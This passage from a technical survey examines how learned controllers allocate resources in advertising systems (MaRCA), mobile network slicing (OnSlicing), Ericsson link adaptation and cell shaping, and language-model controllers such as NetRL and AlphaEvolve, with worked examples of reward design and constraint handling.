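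In offline tests, a separate model trained on past data estimated the revenue. MaRCA's agents scored 97.26%, and the single-agent method from *RL-MPCA* scored 89.47%. The simplest multi-agent method, which adds up the agents' values, scored 95.10%, so most of the gain came from splitting the decision among cooperating agents. Removing any one of the paper's three refinements, which include the variance rule, lowered the score by at most 0.55 points, less than the stated uncertainty of about one point.

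### Putting a price on computation

The system also needs to know what an option will cost before choosing it, and logs rarely record the computing used by a single request. MaRCA first predicts the result of an option, such as the number of candidates that ranking will have to score. It then looks up the cost of that result, which the engineers measured by sending similar requests to test machines at a fixed rate:

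cost per request = share of processor capacity used × total cores ÷ requests per second

If ten 32-core machines run at 60% CPU utilization while handling 400 requests per second, each request uses an average of 0.48 core-seconds. A fitted curve gives the usage for list lengths between those tested.

For each request, MaRCA chooses the combination of options with the highest

expected revenue − λ × computing cost

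This is the penalty form of a constraint from the first section, with λ as the penalty per unit of computation. A component called the revenue-cost balancer keeps adjusting λ so that total load stays close to capacity.

Suppose there are three kinds of request and three levels of processing, with expected revenue in cents:

| Request | Light (1 unit) | Standard (2 units) | Full (4 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
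| A, frequent buyer | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| B, occasional buyer | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| C, rare buyer | 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

At a price of 0.5 cents per unit, A and B get full processing and C gets light, for a total of 9 units. At 1.75 cents, full processing is still best for A, leaving 11 − 7 = 4 cents after the cost of computing. B drops to light processing, which leaves 1.25 cents, compared with 1 for standard and −1 for full. C stays on light processing even though it costs more than it earns, because every request has to get one of the three levels. The three requests now use 6 units.

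### Reacting to load or forecasting it

The simplest balancer uses feedback, like the adaptive multiplier in the first section. Zhou and colleagues use this rule during training:

new λ = λ + α × (load ÷ budget − 1)

with λ never falling below zero and α setting the size of the steps. Suppose capacity is 900 units per period, α is 2.5, and traffic jumps from 100 requests of each kind to 150 for two periods. The last two columns show what would happen if the balancer had a perfect forecast.

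| Period | Requests of each kind | Price, feedback | Load, feedback | Price, forecast | Load, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.50 | 900 | 0.50 | 900 |
| 2 | 150 | 0.50 | 1,350 | 1.75 | 900 |
| 3 | 150 | 1.75 | 900 | 1.75 | 900 |
| 4 | 100 | 1.75 | 600 | 0.50 | 900 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.92 | 700 | 0.50 | 900 |
| 6 | 100 | 0.36 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 900 |
| 7 | 100 | 0.64 | 900 | 0.50 | 900 |

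Feedback overloads the servers for one period when traffic rises. When traffic falls, it leaves capacity idle for two periods and then cuts the price too far. A smaller α would reduce the overshoot but prolong the overload.

MaRCA's preferred balancer uses model predictive control, the method that video players use to plan several chunks ahead. A learned model predicts how load will respond to traffic and price over the next ten periods, and the balancer looks for the sequence of prices that keeps predicted load closest to the budget. Each period counts 40% as much as the one before it, so the first three carry about 94% of the weight, and the balancer in effect plans only a few periods ahead. When load is over budget, the balancer also penalises abrupt changes.

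The budget is a target rather than a hard limit. The reward's main term penalises falling below the budget as heavily as exceeding it by the same amount, although idle servers only waste money, while overloaded ones may fail to answer requests.

In an offline comparison, the forecasting balancer raised use of available capacity from 92.33% to 95.29%. Average overload, counting periods within budget as zero, fell from 2.91% to 0.64% of the budget.

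### The four-week test

Jiang and colleagues then compared five strategies in a four-week A/B test on live traffic. They do not name the platform, which is presumably JD.com's own. Gross merchandise volume is the total value of the goods sold. All figures are changes relative to fixed rules.

| Strategy | Revenue | Merchandise volume | Ads shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DCAF | +3.67% (±0.20) | +6.16% (±3.68) | +4.92% |
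| RL-MPCA | +12.16% (±0.28) | +13.78% (±4.03) | +9.07% |
| MaRCA, feedback | +14.93% (±0.43) | +15.65% (±5.39) | +11.67% |
| MaRCA, forecasting | +16.67% (±0.24) | +18.18% (±3.95) | +14.24% |

After the test, the company extended MaRCA to all production traffic, where it handles hundreds of billions of ad requests a day. Jiang and colleagues say that it has since run through several large sales events and reduced the need for engineers on call. MaRCA and YouTube's MuZero-RC have some of the strongest evidence of production use among the cases so far. However, the company ran the test and reported the results itself, and the paper includes no independent check.

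The 16.67% is the improvement over fixed rules. The full system earned 4.0% more than RL-MPCA, and replacing the feedback balancer with the forecasting one added 1.5%. The paper does not define its ± figures. If they are 95% margins of error, the differences in revenue are well established, but the differences in merchandise volume among the three learned strategies could be due to chance.

MaRCA earned 12.5% more than DCAF, but it's unclear how much of this came from learning. When Zhou and colleagues tested DCAF at Meituan, it controlled only the length of the candidate list, with fixed rules for everything else. If Jiang and colleagues set DCAF up the same way, some of MaRCA's lead came from having more controls. The tests of FIRM also had the problem of comparing systems with different numbers of controls.

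The fixed rules may also have been easy to beat. In a two-week test at Meituan, RL-MPCA raised ad revenue per thousand requests by 0.90% over fixed rules, and order value by 3.68%. In the MaRCA test, total revenue rose by 12.16%. The platforms and measures differ, but a gap this large suggests that the gain depends heavily on how well the operator had tuned its rules.

Jiang and colleagues say that MaRCA needed no additional computing, but they report no load figures from the live test. Zhou and colleagues report that RL-MPCA used 1.5% less computing than fixed rules in a live test at Meituan. *CascadeRec* (2026) describes a deployed recommender that sends only some requests to a more compute-intensive second stage, and reports about 10% lower cost than treating all requests alike. It reports comparable quality for the two approaches but gives no effect sizes, and it cautions that the saving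 includes the effect of other changes made at the same time.

### Advertisers' budgets can inflate the gain

An ordinary A/B test can overstate revenue gains in an advertising market because both groups draw on the same advertisers' budgets. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) calls this cannibalization bias. Suppose an advertiser always spends its full budget of $100 a day, and under the old method $50 goes to each half of the users. If a new method applied to one half attracts $55, only $45 remains for the other. The test shows a 22% gain even though the company still earns $100.

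The remedy is to split each advertiser's budget in advance, reserving half for each group. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) compares this to running two parallel marketplaces. Jiang and colleagues do not mention splitting budgets. If they did not split them, and many advertisers were close to their limits, the gain from moving all traffic to MaRCA would be smaller than 16.67%. This could affect both revenue and merchandise volume, since when ads move from one group to the other, the resulting sales move too.

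### What revenue leaves out

Revenue is closer to what the operator wants than most of the rewards in earlier sections, such as bitrate, which is a proxy for picture quality. A company wants revenue for its own sake and can measure it exactly. Revenue still leaves out several things that matter to users, to advertisers and eventually to the company.

The first is how the system treats people who spend little. In the example, C gets full processing only if the price falls below 0.2 cents, however much traffic there is. MaRCA's inputs include the user's profile, and Jiang and colleagues note that the value of a request varies with demographics. The policy could therefore give some groups less computing at all hours. Seeing a less relevant ad may do a user little harm, but the same method would matter more if it were used to set how much computing goes into a search for products or jobs.

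Low estimates can also be self-reinforcing. If C's requests almost always get light processing, the training data will contain few cases where full processing led to a purchase. Occasionally choosing the processing level at random would help, and so would a minimum level that the price cannot override. Jiang and colleagues do not report results by user group, so their paper does not show who gained or lost. The question of who gains or loses also applies to *CORAL* (2026), where a language-model agent allocates serving capacity across user segments.

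The results also don't cover effects beyond the four weeks. MaRCA showed 14.24% more ads, while revenue per ad rose by only about 2.1%, so most of the extra revenue came with the extra ads. These ads may have filled spaces that would otherwise have stayed empty, or they may have replaced other content. The click-through rate rose by 5.22%, which suggests that the ads were no less relevant in the short term.

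But users can change their behaviour slowly. *Ad-load Balancing via Off-policy Learning in a Content Marketplace* (2023) found that going from zero to two ads in each batch of a content feed raised clicks and short-term revenue but made users less satisfied. According to *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026), clicks may rise at first and then fall as people learn to ignore ads. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) cites an experiment at the music service Pandora in which the effects of changing the number of ads could more than double between two months and a year.

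None of these studies tested MaRCA, but they show that four weeks can be too short. Jiang and colleagues give no revenue comparison from after the test, when all traffic had moved to the new system and there was no control group. Keeping a small share of users on the old rules for a year would have provided one.

Of the outcomes left out of the reward, the paper measured only advertisers' returns. It defines return on investment as merchandise volume divided by advertisers' spending, and reports a change of +1.29% (±3.96). The test found no clear change in either direction. This is mildly reassuring, because a system rewarded for revenue could have gained by charging advertisers more for the same sales. But the measure excludes the cost of goods, and it doesn't show how many buyers would have made the purchase without seeing the ad.

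Zhou and colleagues chose a broader reward, a weighted sum of the advertising fee and the value of the order. This rewards the policy for generating sales as well as fees, but someone has to choose the weights. Neither reward includes a term for whether users come back.

### Is the learned part narrow?

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* concludes that production systems use reinforcement learning for only a narrow part of the decision and keep the existing controller around it. At the ride-hailing company DiDi, an existing matching method assigns drivers to passengers every two seconds, and reinforcement learning only estimates the long-term values that this method uses. At Meta, reinforcement learning tunes the parameters of an existing bidding rule, and engineers discard the neural networks after training.

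MaRCA is not among the deployments the survey lists, so it provides a separate test of the finding, and it mostly fits. The reinforcement learning only estimates revenue. Load tests measure how much computing power each option uses, the balancer sets how heavily that use counts against revenue, and a fixed formula determines the choice. MaRCA keeps the existing models that score the ads and adjusts only how much computation they do. This design is close to DiDi's, and also to Fugu's, where a conventional planner uses a learned forecast.

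The older protections also seem to remain. MaRCA's cost formula includes a term for "elastic degradation", the practice of cutting back processing under heavy load, so that mechanism apparently still operates. Zhou and colleagues explicitly describe a separate feedback controller at Meituan that monitors failures and processor use. If the system is in trouble, the controller shortens the candidate lists for all requests, regardless of the learned policy's decisions.

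However, MaRCA's learned values influence every stage of every ad request, which is much broader than tuning one bidding rule. Learning supplies only one input to a formula, but an error in that input could affect the whole advertising business.

The survey also finds that improvements over established methods are typically about one or two percent. MaRCA's 16.67% gain over fixed rules is far above that range, its 4.0% lead over RL-MPCA is much closer, and the 1.5% from the new balancer is within it. The 16.67% may not be comparable with the survey's figure, which describes gains over methods that were already effective, because Jiang and colleagues do not say whether the company had been using the fixed rules before the test.

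## Sharing mobile radio capacity among services

When a mobile operator sells a factory or a broadcaster a guaranteed level of service over the same network that everyone else's phones use, it has less freedom in how it allocates capacity. An advertising system has more freedom because the company has promised the shopper nothing, so it can use less computation on an unprofitable request.

A base station divides its radio channel into resource blocks, which are narrow frequency bands that it assigns to phones for about a millisecond at a time. A 40 MHz 5G channel, for example, can have 106 blocks of 360 kHz each. A block carries much more data to a phone with a strong signal than to one at the edge of the cell, because the base station can send more bits in it without causing errors. A scheduler that only maximised total throughput would therefore give most blocks to phones with strong signals.

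Network slicing divides one physical network into several virtual ones, called slices, each with its own guarantees. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Network Slicing with Heterogeneous Resource Requirements* (Koo, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that serves many sensors that each send little data, phones that need high throughput, and vehicles that need short delays. Besides radio capacity, a slice includes bandwidth on the cables behind the base station, and processor time and memory on the operator's servers.

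### Why a guarantee is a limit

Suppose a factory's remote-control slice needs 20 of a base station's 100 blocks to deliver its commands on time. Moving 10 of those 20 blocks to a video slice adds 5 Mbps of video but makes 4% of the factory's commands late. If the reward is total Mbps minus w for each percentage point of late commands, the policy will move the blocks whenever w is below 1.25.

The extra 5 Mbps goes to the viewers, so it does not compensate the factory for late commands. Breaking the guarantee also raises the policy's reward most when video demand is high, which is when the factory most needs protection. The guarantee is therefore a constraint, like the SLOs of cloud services, unless the contract sets a price for breaking it. Even then, the agreed refund may be much smaller than the factory's loss.

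Researchers often leave this constraint out. Koo and colleagues write that the operator must keep strict guarantees for every slice, but their policy minimises a weighted sum of delay and resource cost. Their only hard limits are on the total bandwidth and computing power in use. In *Optimized Power and Cell Individual Offset for Cellular Load Balancing*, Alsuhli, Banawan and colleagues use a reward that trades total throughput against the number of users with coverage.

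### OnSlicing

*OnSlicing* (Liu, Choi and Han, 2021) describes a system that treats the guarantee as a limit and learns on real network equipment instead of in a simulator. Each slice has its own policy, which makes a decision every 15 minutes. The policy observes the time of day, the slice's recent traffic and performance, its users' signal quality, and how busy the radio link and servers are. It also observes the slice's total shortfall so far that day, which determines how much more shortfall is allowed before the day ends.

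Each action sets ten values. Three are for sending data to phones: the radio bandwidth, the scheduling method and a safety margin that packs fewer bits into each block to avoid errors. Another three are the same settings for receiving data. The other four are the bandwidth and path through the cable network, the processor time and the memory.

The reward is minus the total of six of these, the ones that use up resources. All six have the same weight, so a 10-point saving in memory makes up for using 10 points more radio bandwidth, although spectrum is usually much scarcer. Violations go into a separate cost:

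cost = 1 − (measured performance ÷ required performance)

with the result kept between 0 and 1. If a video slice needs 30 frames per second and gets 20, the cost is 0.33. Exceeding the requirement earns nothing, so a good hour cannot offset a bad one. The average cost over a day must not exceed 0.05.

This limit is looser than the 95% guarantee Liu and colleagues describe, and the learning method can enforce it only as written. A video slice that ran at 28.5 frames per second all day would pass without ever reaching its target of 30, because its average shortfall would be 5%. So would one that failed completely for 72 minutes and met its target for the rest of the day. The remote-control slice in their tests is supposed to deliver 99.999% of its transmissions, but under the published formula it would also pass at 95%, which means losing one message in 20 instead of one in 100,000.

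### Two updates of the multiplier

OnSlicing sets the penalty on violations with the adaptive multiplier λ from the first section:

new λ = λ + ε × (average cost − 0.05)

where ε is the step size. Suppose that the video slice has two possible policies. The lean one uses 20% of the resources and has an average cost of 0.11, while the generous one uses 30% and has a cost of 0.03. Each policy's score is minus its resource use, minus λ times its cost. Let λ start at 1, with ε = 5 and one update per day, and assume that training always finds the better policy.

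| Update | λ before | Score, lean | Score, generous | Policy in use | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | −0.310 | −0.330 | Lean | 1.0 + 5 × 0.06 = 1.3 |
| Second | 1.3 | −0.343 | −0.339 | Generous | 1.3 − 5 × 0.02 = 1.2 |

At 1.2 the lean policy is ahead again. As in the office example, training settles into a cycle. Here the cycle is one lean day and three generous ones, with an average cost exactly at the limit. The formula limits only the expected cost, so it is satisfied even though the slice breaks its daily limit one day in four. Because OnSlicing learns while it serves users, these bad days would harm them, which would not happen in a simulator.

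### What takes over when a violation threatens

OnSlicing therefore keeps a hand-written rule in reserve. Before each decision, a second neural network estimates the cost that the rule would incur if it ran the slice for the rest of the day, and how uncertain that estimate is. The rule takes over until the end of the day if

cost so far + expected cost under the rule + η × uncertainty ≥ 4.8

The 4.8 is the day's allowance, 0.05 for each of 96 periods, and η sets how cautious the system is. Suppose η = 2, the cost so far is 3.6, and the network predicts that the rule will add 0.6, with an uncertainty of 0.2. The total is 3.6 + 0.6 + 2 × 0.2 = 4.6, so the learned policy continues. If the next period adds 0.3 and the estimate stays the same, the total is 4.9 and the rule takes over. If the system waited until the cost itself reached 4.8, any cost the rule added would exceed the allowance.

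OnSlicing monitors the violations directly, whereas the safeguards in the autoscaler AWARE monitor the reward. Before it goes live, OnSlicing trains offline to imitate the rule, so it starts out performing about as well as the rule does.

The slices' policies act separately and may together request more than the network has. Cutting every request in proportion, as Koo and colleagues do, can leave a slice short of what it needs. OnSlicing instead gives each resource a penalty that rises while requests exceed capacity. Another neural network then adjusts each slice's request in response to the penalties while trying to preserve the slice's performance.

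Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Safe RAN Control*, propose a stricter safeguard than OnSlicing's, which tolerates small shortfalls until the allowance runs low. An engineer writes a safety rule about the network's performance, and software checks the learner's proposed actions against it using a simplified model of the network. Ericsson, the Swedish equipment maker where the researchers work, calls this a shield because it blocks unsafe actions before they reach the network. Its protection depends on the accuracy of the simplified model, which comes from the learning process itself.

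### Results on the testbed

Liu and colleagues tested OnSlicing with small 4G and 5G base stations and three smartphones inside a metal enclosure that kept out interference. Separate slices carried augmented reality, video and remote-control messages. Demand followed records from an Italian mobile network. The test compressed each 15-minute period into five seconds, so a day took eight minutes. The table shows the results after learning finished.

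| Method | Resources used | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| OnSlicing | 20.19% | 0% |
| OnRL, an earlier learned method | 23.08% | 15.40% |
| Hand-written rule | 52.18% | 0% |
| Optimisation with a mathematical model | 59.04% | 3.13% |

OnSlicing used 61.3% fewer resources than the rule. The paper's abstract pairs this figure with a violation rate of 0.06%, but that rate comes from the learning phase, when OnSlicing used 29.07% of the resources, about 44% less than the rule.

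The fallback reduced violations during learning. The violation rate was 2.94% without it and 0.33% when the rule took over only after the limit had been broken. A policy with a fixed penalty sometimes had violation rates above 30%. Adding large errors to the cost estimates eliminated the savings but did fairly little harm to the service. With these errors, OnSlicing used 52.91% of the resources, slightly more than the rule, and had a violation rate of 1.03%.

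A fallback rule can protect the guarantee only if the rule itself can meet it. In another test with a fixed method of packing bits, the 4G network averaged 0.66% violations because it lacked the capacity for peak traffic.

Some of the savings may also come from the learned policy having more controls, as with FIRM. The researchers built the rule around two or three key settings per slice, while the learned policy adjusts ten.

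Learning usually took fewer than 100 rounds of 1,000 decisions each. At one decision every 15 minutes, 100 rounds would take almost three years. Liu and colleagues expect learning on an operator's network to take weeks or months, and point out that starting from the rule's behaviour makes the wait less harmful. But traffic could change considerably while the system is learning.

### Discounting and long-run service

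OnSlicing adds up a day's rewards without discounting them. Koo and colleagues use a discount factor γ below 1, partly as a "mathematical trick" to keep an infinite sum finite. With γ = 0.99 and a decision every 15 minutes, a reward one day away counts for 38% of its value and one a week away for about 0.1%.

Suppose that reorganising a cell's frequencies disrupts service at a one-off cost of 150, then raises the reward by 1 in every later period. The change pays for itself after 150 periods, or about a day and a half. But the discounted value of the improvement is only

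0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + … = 99

so the policy never makes the change. Raising γ to 0.999 would increase the value to 999 and reverse the decision, but learning generally becomes slower and noisier as γ approaches 1. A controller that acts every millisecond would need a γ much closer to 1 to look equally far ahead.

Average-reward methods drop the discount and maximise the long-run average reward per period:

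ρ = limit of (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) ÷ T as T grows

The one-off penalty of 150 disappears from this average, while the improvement of 1 remains. To judge a single action, the learner estimates ρ and adds up the differences (r₁ − ρ) + (r₂ − ρ) + …, which measure how much better or worse than average the rewards are after that action. The job scheduler Decima uses this kind of average because its stream of jobs never ends.

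A temporary failure, even one that lasts a month, does not affect an average taken over infinite time. A 99% average over a year would still allow more than three and a half days without service. A guarantee therefore has to specify the period over which service is averaged.

OnSlicing limits poor service over each calendar day. The policy's inputs include the time and how much of the day's allowance remains, and it earns more reward for using fewer resources. If most of the allowance is left in the evening, the policy can earn more by cutting resources and letting the service deteriorate until midnight. The violation rate would not reveal this, because the service would stay within the daily limit. Applying the limit to every rolling 24-hour period would remove the fixed deadline.

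### Controllers with conflicting rewards

Operators increasingly run their radio controllers as separate apps, called rApps, on a shared platform. Ericsson claims more than 100 rApps for its own platform, according to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026). Some have aims that could conflict. Rimedo Labs offers a reinforcement-learning app that saves energy by switching off part of an antenna's electronics when demand is low, while Ericsson's cell-shaping apps adjust antennas to carry more traffic. These apps could interfere with each other even though they change different settings.

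The conflict is more direct when two apps control the same setting. Suppose that one app wants an antenna tilted down by 4 degrees, to reach distant users, and another wants 8 degrees, to reduce interference with the next cell. Their rewards are

−(tilt − 4)² and −(tilt − 8)²

If the two apps take turns setting the tilt, it alternates between 4 and 8 degrees. Each app scores 0 half the time and −16 the other half, for an average of −8. At a steady 6 degrees, each would score −4, so both do worse by taking turns than they would by compromising. More training would not help, because each app already picks the best tilt for its own reward.

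One remedy is to have a single policy control the related settings. Alsuhli and colleagues do this with transmission power and the thresholds at which phones move to a neighbouring cell. Using a single policy brings back the problem of choosing reward weights.

Another option is to let the platform decide. Ericsson's *rApps for best user experience* describes a platform that avoids contradictory proposals and always implements the proposal with the "highest positive impact". To compare a 3% rise in throughput with a 5% cut in energy use, the platform needs a common scale, so someone still has to set the weights. Prices like OnSlicing's would not resolve the conflict over tilt, because slices can divide resource blocks but an antenna can have only one tilt at a time.

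### BT's scheduler in London

In November 2026, the British operator BT announced that it had deployed an Ericsson scheduler across the London network of its mobile brand, EE. The software performs link adaptation, which means choosing how many bits to pack into each transmission. Clubic's *Sans nouvelle antenne, Bouygues Telecom accélère grandement sa 5G* (2026) explains that packing in too many bits causes errors that force the network to resend data, while packing in too few wastes capacity.

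BT reports 26% higher average download throughput and over 13% better spectral efficiency (the amount of data carried per unit of spectrum) than with conventional link adaptation, according to Voice&Data (2026). The throughput gain may be larger because a new download gets all the added capacity if other users' traffic stays the same. Suppose a cell can carry 100 Mbps and other users take 50, which leaves 50 for a new download. If better link adaptation raises the capacity to 113 Mbps, the download gets 63, an increase of 26%. In that case, the 13% would better measure the software's own contribution, and the 26% would depend on how busy the network was. BT has not confirmed this explanation. It also published no speeds in Mbps and no results by neighbourhood, according to TelecomTalk's *How a Software Update Made EE’s London 5G Downloads 26% Faster* (2026).

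Other operators have reported smaller gains from Ericsson's AI-based link adaptation. *Ericsson, Bell Canada boost performance with AI-native link adaptation* (RCR Wireless, 2025) covers the first field test, and Ericsson (2026) describes trials at T-Mobile in the United States.

| Operator | Download throughput | Spectral efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Bell Canada, field test, 2025 | Up to 20% | Up to 10% |
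| T-Mobile, trials, 2026 | Up to 15% | Close to 10% |
| Bouygues Telecom, trial, 2026 | 13% on average, up to 21% | Up to 19.5% |
| BT, London deployment, 2026 | 26% on average | Over 13% |

BT's average is higher than the other operators' best results. Differences in traffic, equipment or the quality of the old settings could explain this, but the published figures don't show which.

It is also unclear whether BT's gains come from reinforcement learning, so the 26% should not count as a success for it. Ericsson says that its link adaptation in a trial with the Australian operator Optus uses an AI model "with reinforcement learning". Its T-Mobile announcement, however, describes a neural network that predicts radio conditions. Engineers could train such a network on recorded examples instead, as Puffer's researchers trained Fugu to predict download times. Neither Voice&Data nor TelecomTalk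 mentions reinforcement learning in its account of the London deployment, and the companies do not appear to have disclosed how they trained that version or what reward they used, if any.

The technology is meant to maximise throughput and spectral efficiency, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *AT&T and Ericsson boost Cloud RAN performance with AI-native software*. That aim would not suit every slice. Suppose one setting sends 100 kilobits with a 10% chance of failure and another sends 140 kilobits with a 30% chance. The second delivers more on average (98 kilobits against 90), but the first would suit a remote-control slice better because it fails a third as often.

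### Verizon's cell shaping

An app called AAS Cell Shaper, which adjusts the vertical angle and width of an antenna's beams, is a clearer case, since Ericsson says it uses reinforcement learning. In November 2026, Ericsson and the American operator Verizon reported that the app raised download throughput by up to 8.9% and upload throughput by up to 8%, according to Investing News Network's *Verizon and Ericsson partner to transform AI-native Autonomous Networks*.

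Ericsson describes the app's objective only in general terms, such as improving users' experience and moving traffic from congested cells to neighbours with spare capacity. The product page does not give the reward. The reward's details matter because changing one antenna can help its own cell and harm the next. In work on the related task of setting antenna tilt, Mendo, Outes-Carnero and colleagues (2023), also at Ericsson, write that this tradeoff varies from case to case and is hard to estimate. The published gains don't show how the app weighs one cell against another, or whether users in some cells got slower service.

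The figures are also the best results, not averages, and the announcement does not describe the baseline or the length of the test. The announcement calls the app "fully autonomous", but the product page lists it as not closed-loop. That would normally mean a person or another system has to approve its changes, though the announcement and the product page may describe different versions. Verizon's results are evidence that an operator has used reinforcement learning on a live network, but they do not show that it beat a well-tuned rule.

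The Japanese operator SoftBank reported a larger gain from a similar system that, as far as its published description shows, didn't rely on reinforcement learning. At Expo 2025 in Osaka, software changed the base stations' beam patterns as crowds moved. Average download throughput during sudden changes in traffic rose 24%, from 76.9 to 95.5 Mbps, according to RCR Wireless' *SoftBank, Ericsson use AI to optimize massive MIMO coverage* (2026). Mynavi News' *ソフトバンクら、AI活用し急激な通信量変動に対応する基地局最適化システム 万博で実証* (2026) reports that the engineers trained the model on labelled examples of how different beam patterns had performed. The 24% and Verizon's 8.9% come from different conditions, so they don't show which method is better. But supervised learning may be enough when a network has only a few beam patterns to choose from and engineers can measure each one in advance.

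## Language models as controllers and as authors of allocation code

In most of the cases so far, engineers trained a small neural network from scratch for one task. More recently, researchers have approached allocation in three ways using large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text and computer code.

| Use | Example | What the language model produces | When it acts |
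|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | NetRL | A single network decision | At every decision |
| Author of code | AlphaEvolve, Glia | A program that makes the decisions | Only during design |
| Adjuster of a live system | CORAL | New settings for the system | Every three days |

Only NetRL is reinforcement learning in the sense used so far, where training changes a neural network so that it earns more reward. AlphaEvolve, Glia and CORAL leave the language model unchanged and put the results of earlier attempts into its prompts. They still search for whatever raises a numerical score, so a mistake in the score can do the same damage as a mistake in a reward.

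### NetRL: comparing every action from the same state

In *NetRL*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2026) adapt Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, to three tasks: choosing video bitrates, assigning jobs to servers and setting sending rates. The input combines a written description of the task with network measurements. The researchers replace the layer that normally produces words with one that gives a probability for each permitted action, so the policy cannot choose an invalid one. All three tasks use the same design, but each has its own trained policy.

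Each policy first learns to imitate an existing controller: MPC for video, Decima for jobs and BBR for sending rates. Reinforcement learning then improves it in a simulator:

1. Starting from one state, the simulator tries every permitted action.
2. It follows each action for up to four decisions, keeping only the most promising branches.
3. It averages the discounted rewards along the remaining branches, which gives a value for each starting action.
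4. It subtracts the average value of the whole group of actions and divides by the group's standard deviation.
5. Training makes the actions with above-average values more likely. It limits the size of each update and penalises the policy for moving away from the network that the imitation stage produced.

Suppose three bitrates have values of 2, 5 and 8. After the fourth step, they become −1.22, 0 and +1.22. All three start from the same state, so a good or bad connection at that moment does not distort the comparison. However, values of 4.99, 5.00 and 5.01 become the same three numbers, so a choice that hardly matters influences training as much as one that decides whether the video stalls. MuZero-RC's win-or-loss reward had the same weakness. Keeping the most promising branches also tends to make the values too high, and it can discard an action whose benefit comes late. Peng and colleagues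 accept that the estimates may be biased.

NetRL's rewards come from existing simulators, and the paper does not give their formulas. They favor a high QoE score for video, short completion times for jobs, and, for sending rates, a high "network utility" that weighs throughput against excess delay. NetRL's training signal therefore omits whatever these measures leave out. Average completion time can be short even when large jobs wait a long time, and the utility, as described, has no term for other senders. The written task description does not fill these gaps, because it is only an input and training still optimizes the simulator's reward.

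### NetRL's results

The table compares NetRL with the strongest competing method on each task. It also shows two reduced versions of NetRL, one that learns only by imitation and one that uses GRPO (a standard reinforcement-learning method for language models) without the branching search. NetLLM is an earlier language-model controller that learns by imitation, BOLA is a hand-written rule, and Genet is another reinforcement-learning system.

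| Task and measure | Strongest rival | Imitation only | Standard GRPO | NetRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video, QoE (higher is better) | 0.72 (NetLLM and BOLA) | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Jobs, completion time (lower is better) | 3.02 (Genet) | 3.83 | 2.71 | 2.65 |
| Sending rates, utility (higher is better) | 0.29 (Orca) | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Standard GRPO already beats every rival, so the branching search accounts for only part of the lead. Oddly, the sending-rate policy scored 0.33 after only imitating BBR, which itself scored 0.21. The paper does not explain this gap, which raises doubts about whether the simulator tests BBR fairly. The researchers repeated their tests across network conditions rather than across independent training runs, so a lucky training run could explain some of the improvement.

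The video policy was tested on unfamiliar connections, without retraining, using two sets of synthetic traces that were harder than the broadband traces used in training. The NetLLM figures for these sets are calculated from the percentage leads that the paper reports.

| Controller | Standard test | First synthetic set | Second synthetic set |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetRL | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| BOLA | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
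| NetLLM | 0.72 | about 0.40 | about 0.52 |

NetRL stayed ahead of BOLA on both. Peng and colleagues attribute BOLA's lower scores to fixed rules that adapt poorly, but BOLA lost 42% and 22% of its score, and NetRL lost a similar 40% and 24%. NetRL scored higher in every test but was no more robust. The traces were synthetic, so these results don't show how NetRL would perform for real viewers, with whom Pensieve's results were disappointing.

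A decision takes 15 milliseconds on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor. That is fast enough for video, where a player needs one decision every few seconds. But if each viewer needs a decision every four seconds and the processor handles them one at a time, it can serve only about 270 viewers. Handling viewers in batches would raise that number. A rule like BOLA doesn't need such a processor. A 15-millisecond decision is far too slow for congestion control in a data centre, where hand-written algorithms decide in about a microsecond.

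Peng and colleagues list two limitations: they ran every test in simulation, and their method handles only discrete actions, meaning a choice from a fixed list. The second limitation arises because training tries every action at the starting state. This is easy with six bitrates, but a controller with ten settings, like OnSlicing's, would have almost 10 million combinations even if each setting had only five levels.

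### AlphaEvolve and Google's cluster scheduler

A program written by a language model avoids the delay because the model is not involved when the program runs. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* describes a Google DeepMind system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program and an evaluator runs and scores each version. A database stores the results, and later prompts include some of the better programs for the models to build on.

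Google used an early version to improve Borg, which assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine has stranded resources when it has run out of one resource, such as memory, and can't use what remains of another. The search began with the rule already in production and arrived at a replacement only a few lines long. Let c be the job's processor requirement divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and m the same ratio for memory. Borg favours the machine with the highest

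score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The last two terms are smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule prefers machines where the job would take the same share of both resources. The first two terms favour machines with more room. Suppose a job needs 4 cores and 16 GB of memory:

| Machine | Free capacity | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 cores, 20 GB | 0.1 | 0.8 | −9.03 |
| B | 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.00 |
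| C | 16 cores, 64 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.50 |

The job goes to C. Placing it on A would have left 36 cores sharing only 4 GB of memory. Before applying the formula, Borg rules out machines that cannot run the job, so even a bad formula could not produce an impossible placement.

During the search, a simulator scored each candidate on past workloads from Google's data centres. The engineers then tested the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and deployed it across the fleet. Measurements after deployment showed that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, though Google gives no margin of error. The rule had been in production for over a year when Google DeepMind published *AlphaEvolve* (2025). This is stronger evidence of production use than exists for DeepRM, Decima or their successors. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports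 that algorithms optimised by the system now run in critical parts of Google's infrastructure.

Google chose this approach over deep reinforcement learning because, according to the white paper, the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. The paper gives no figures for reinforcement learning, so readers can't tell how far behind it was or how much effort went into it. The practical reasons are easier to accept, because an engineer can work out by hand why a formula with four terms placed a job badly.

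### Glia: experiments before code

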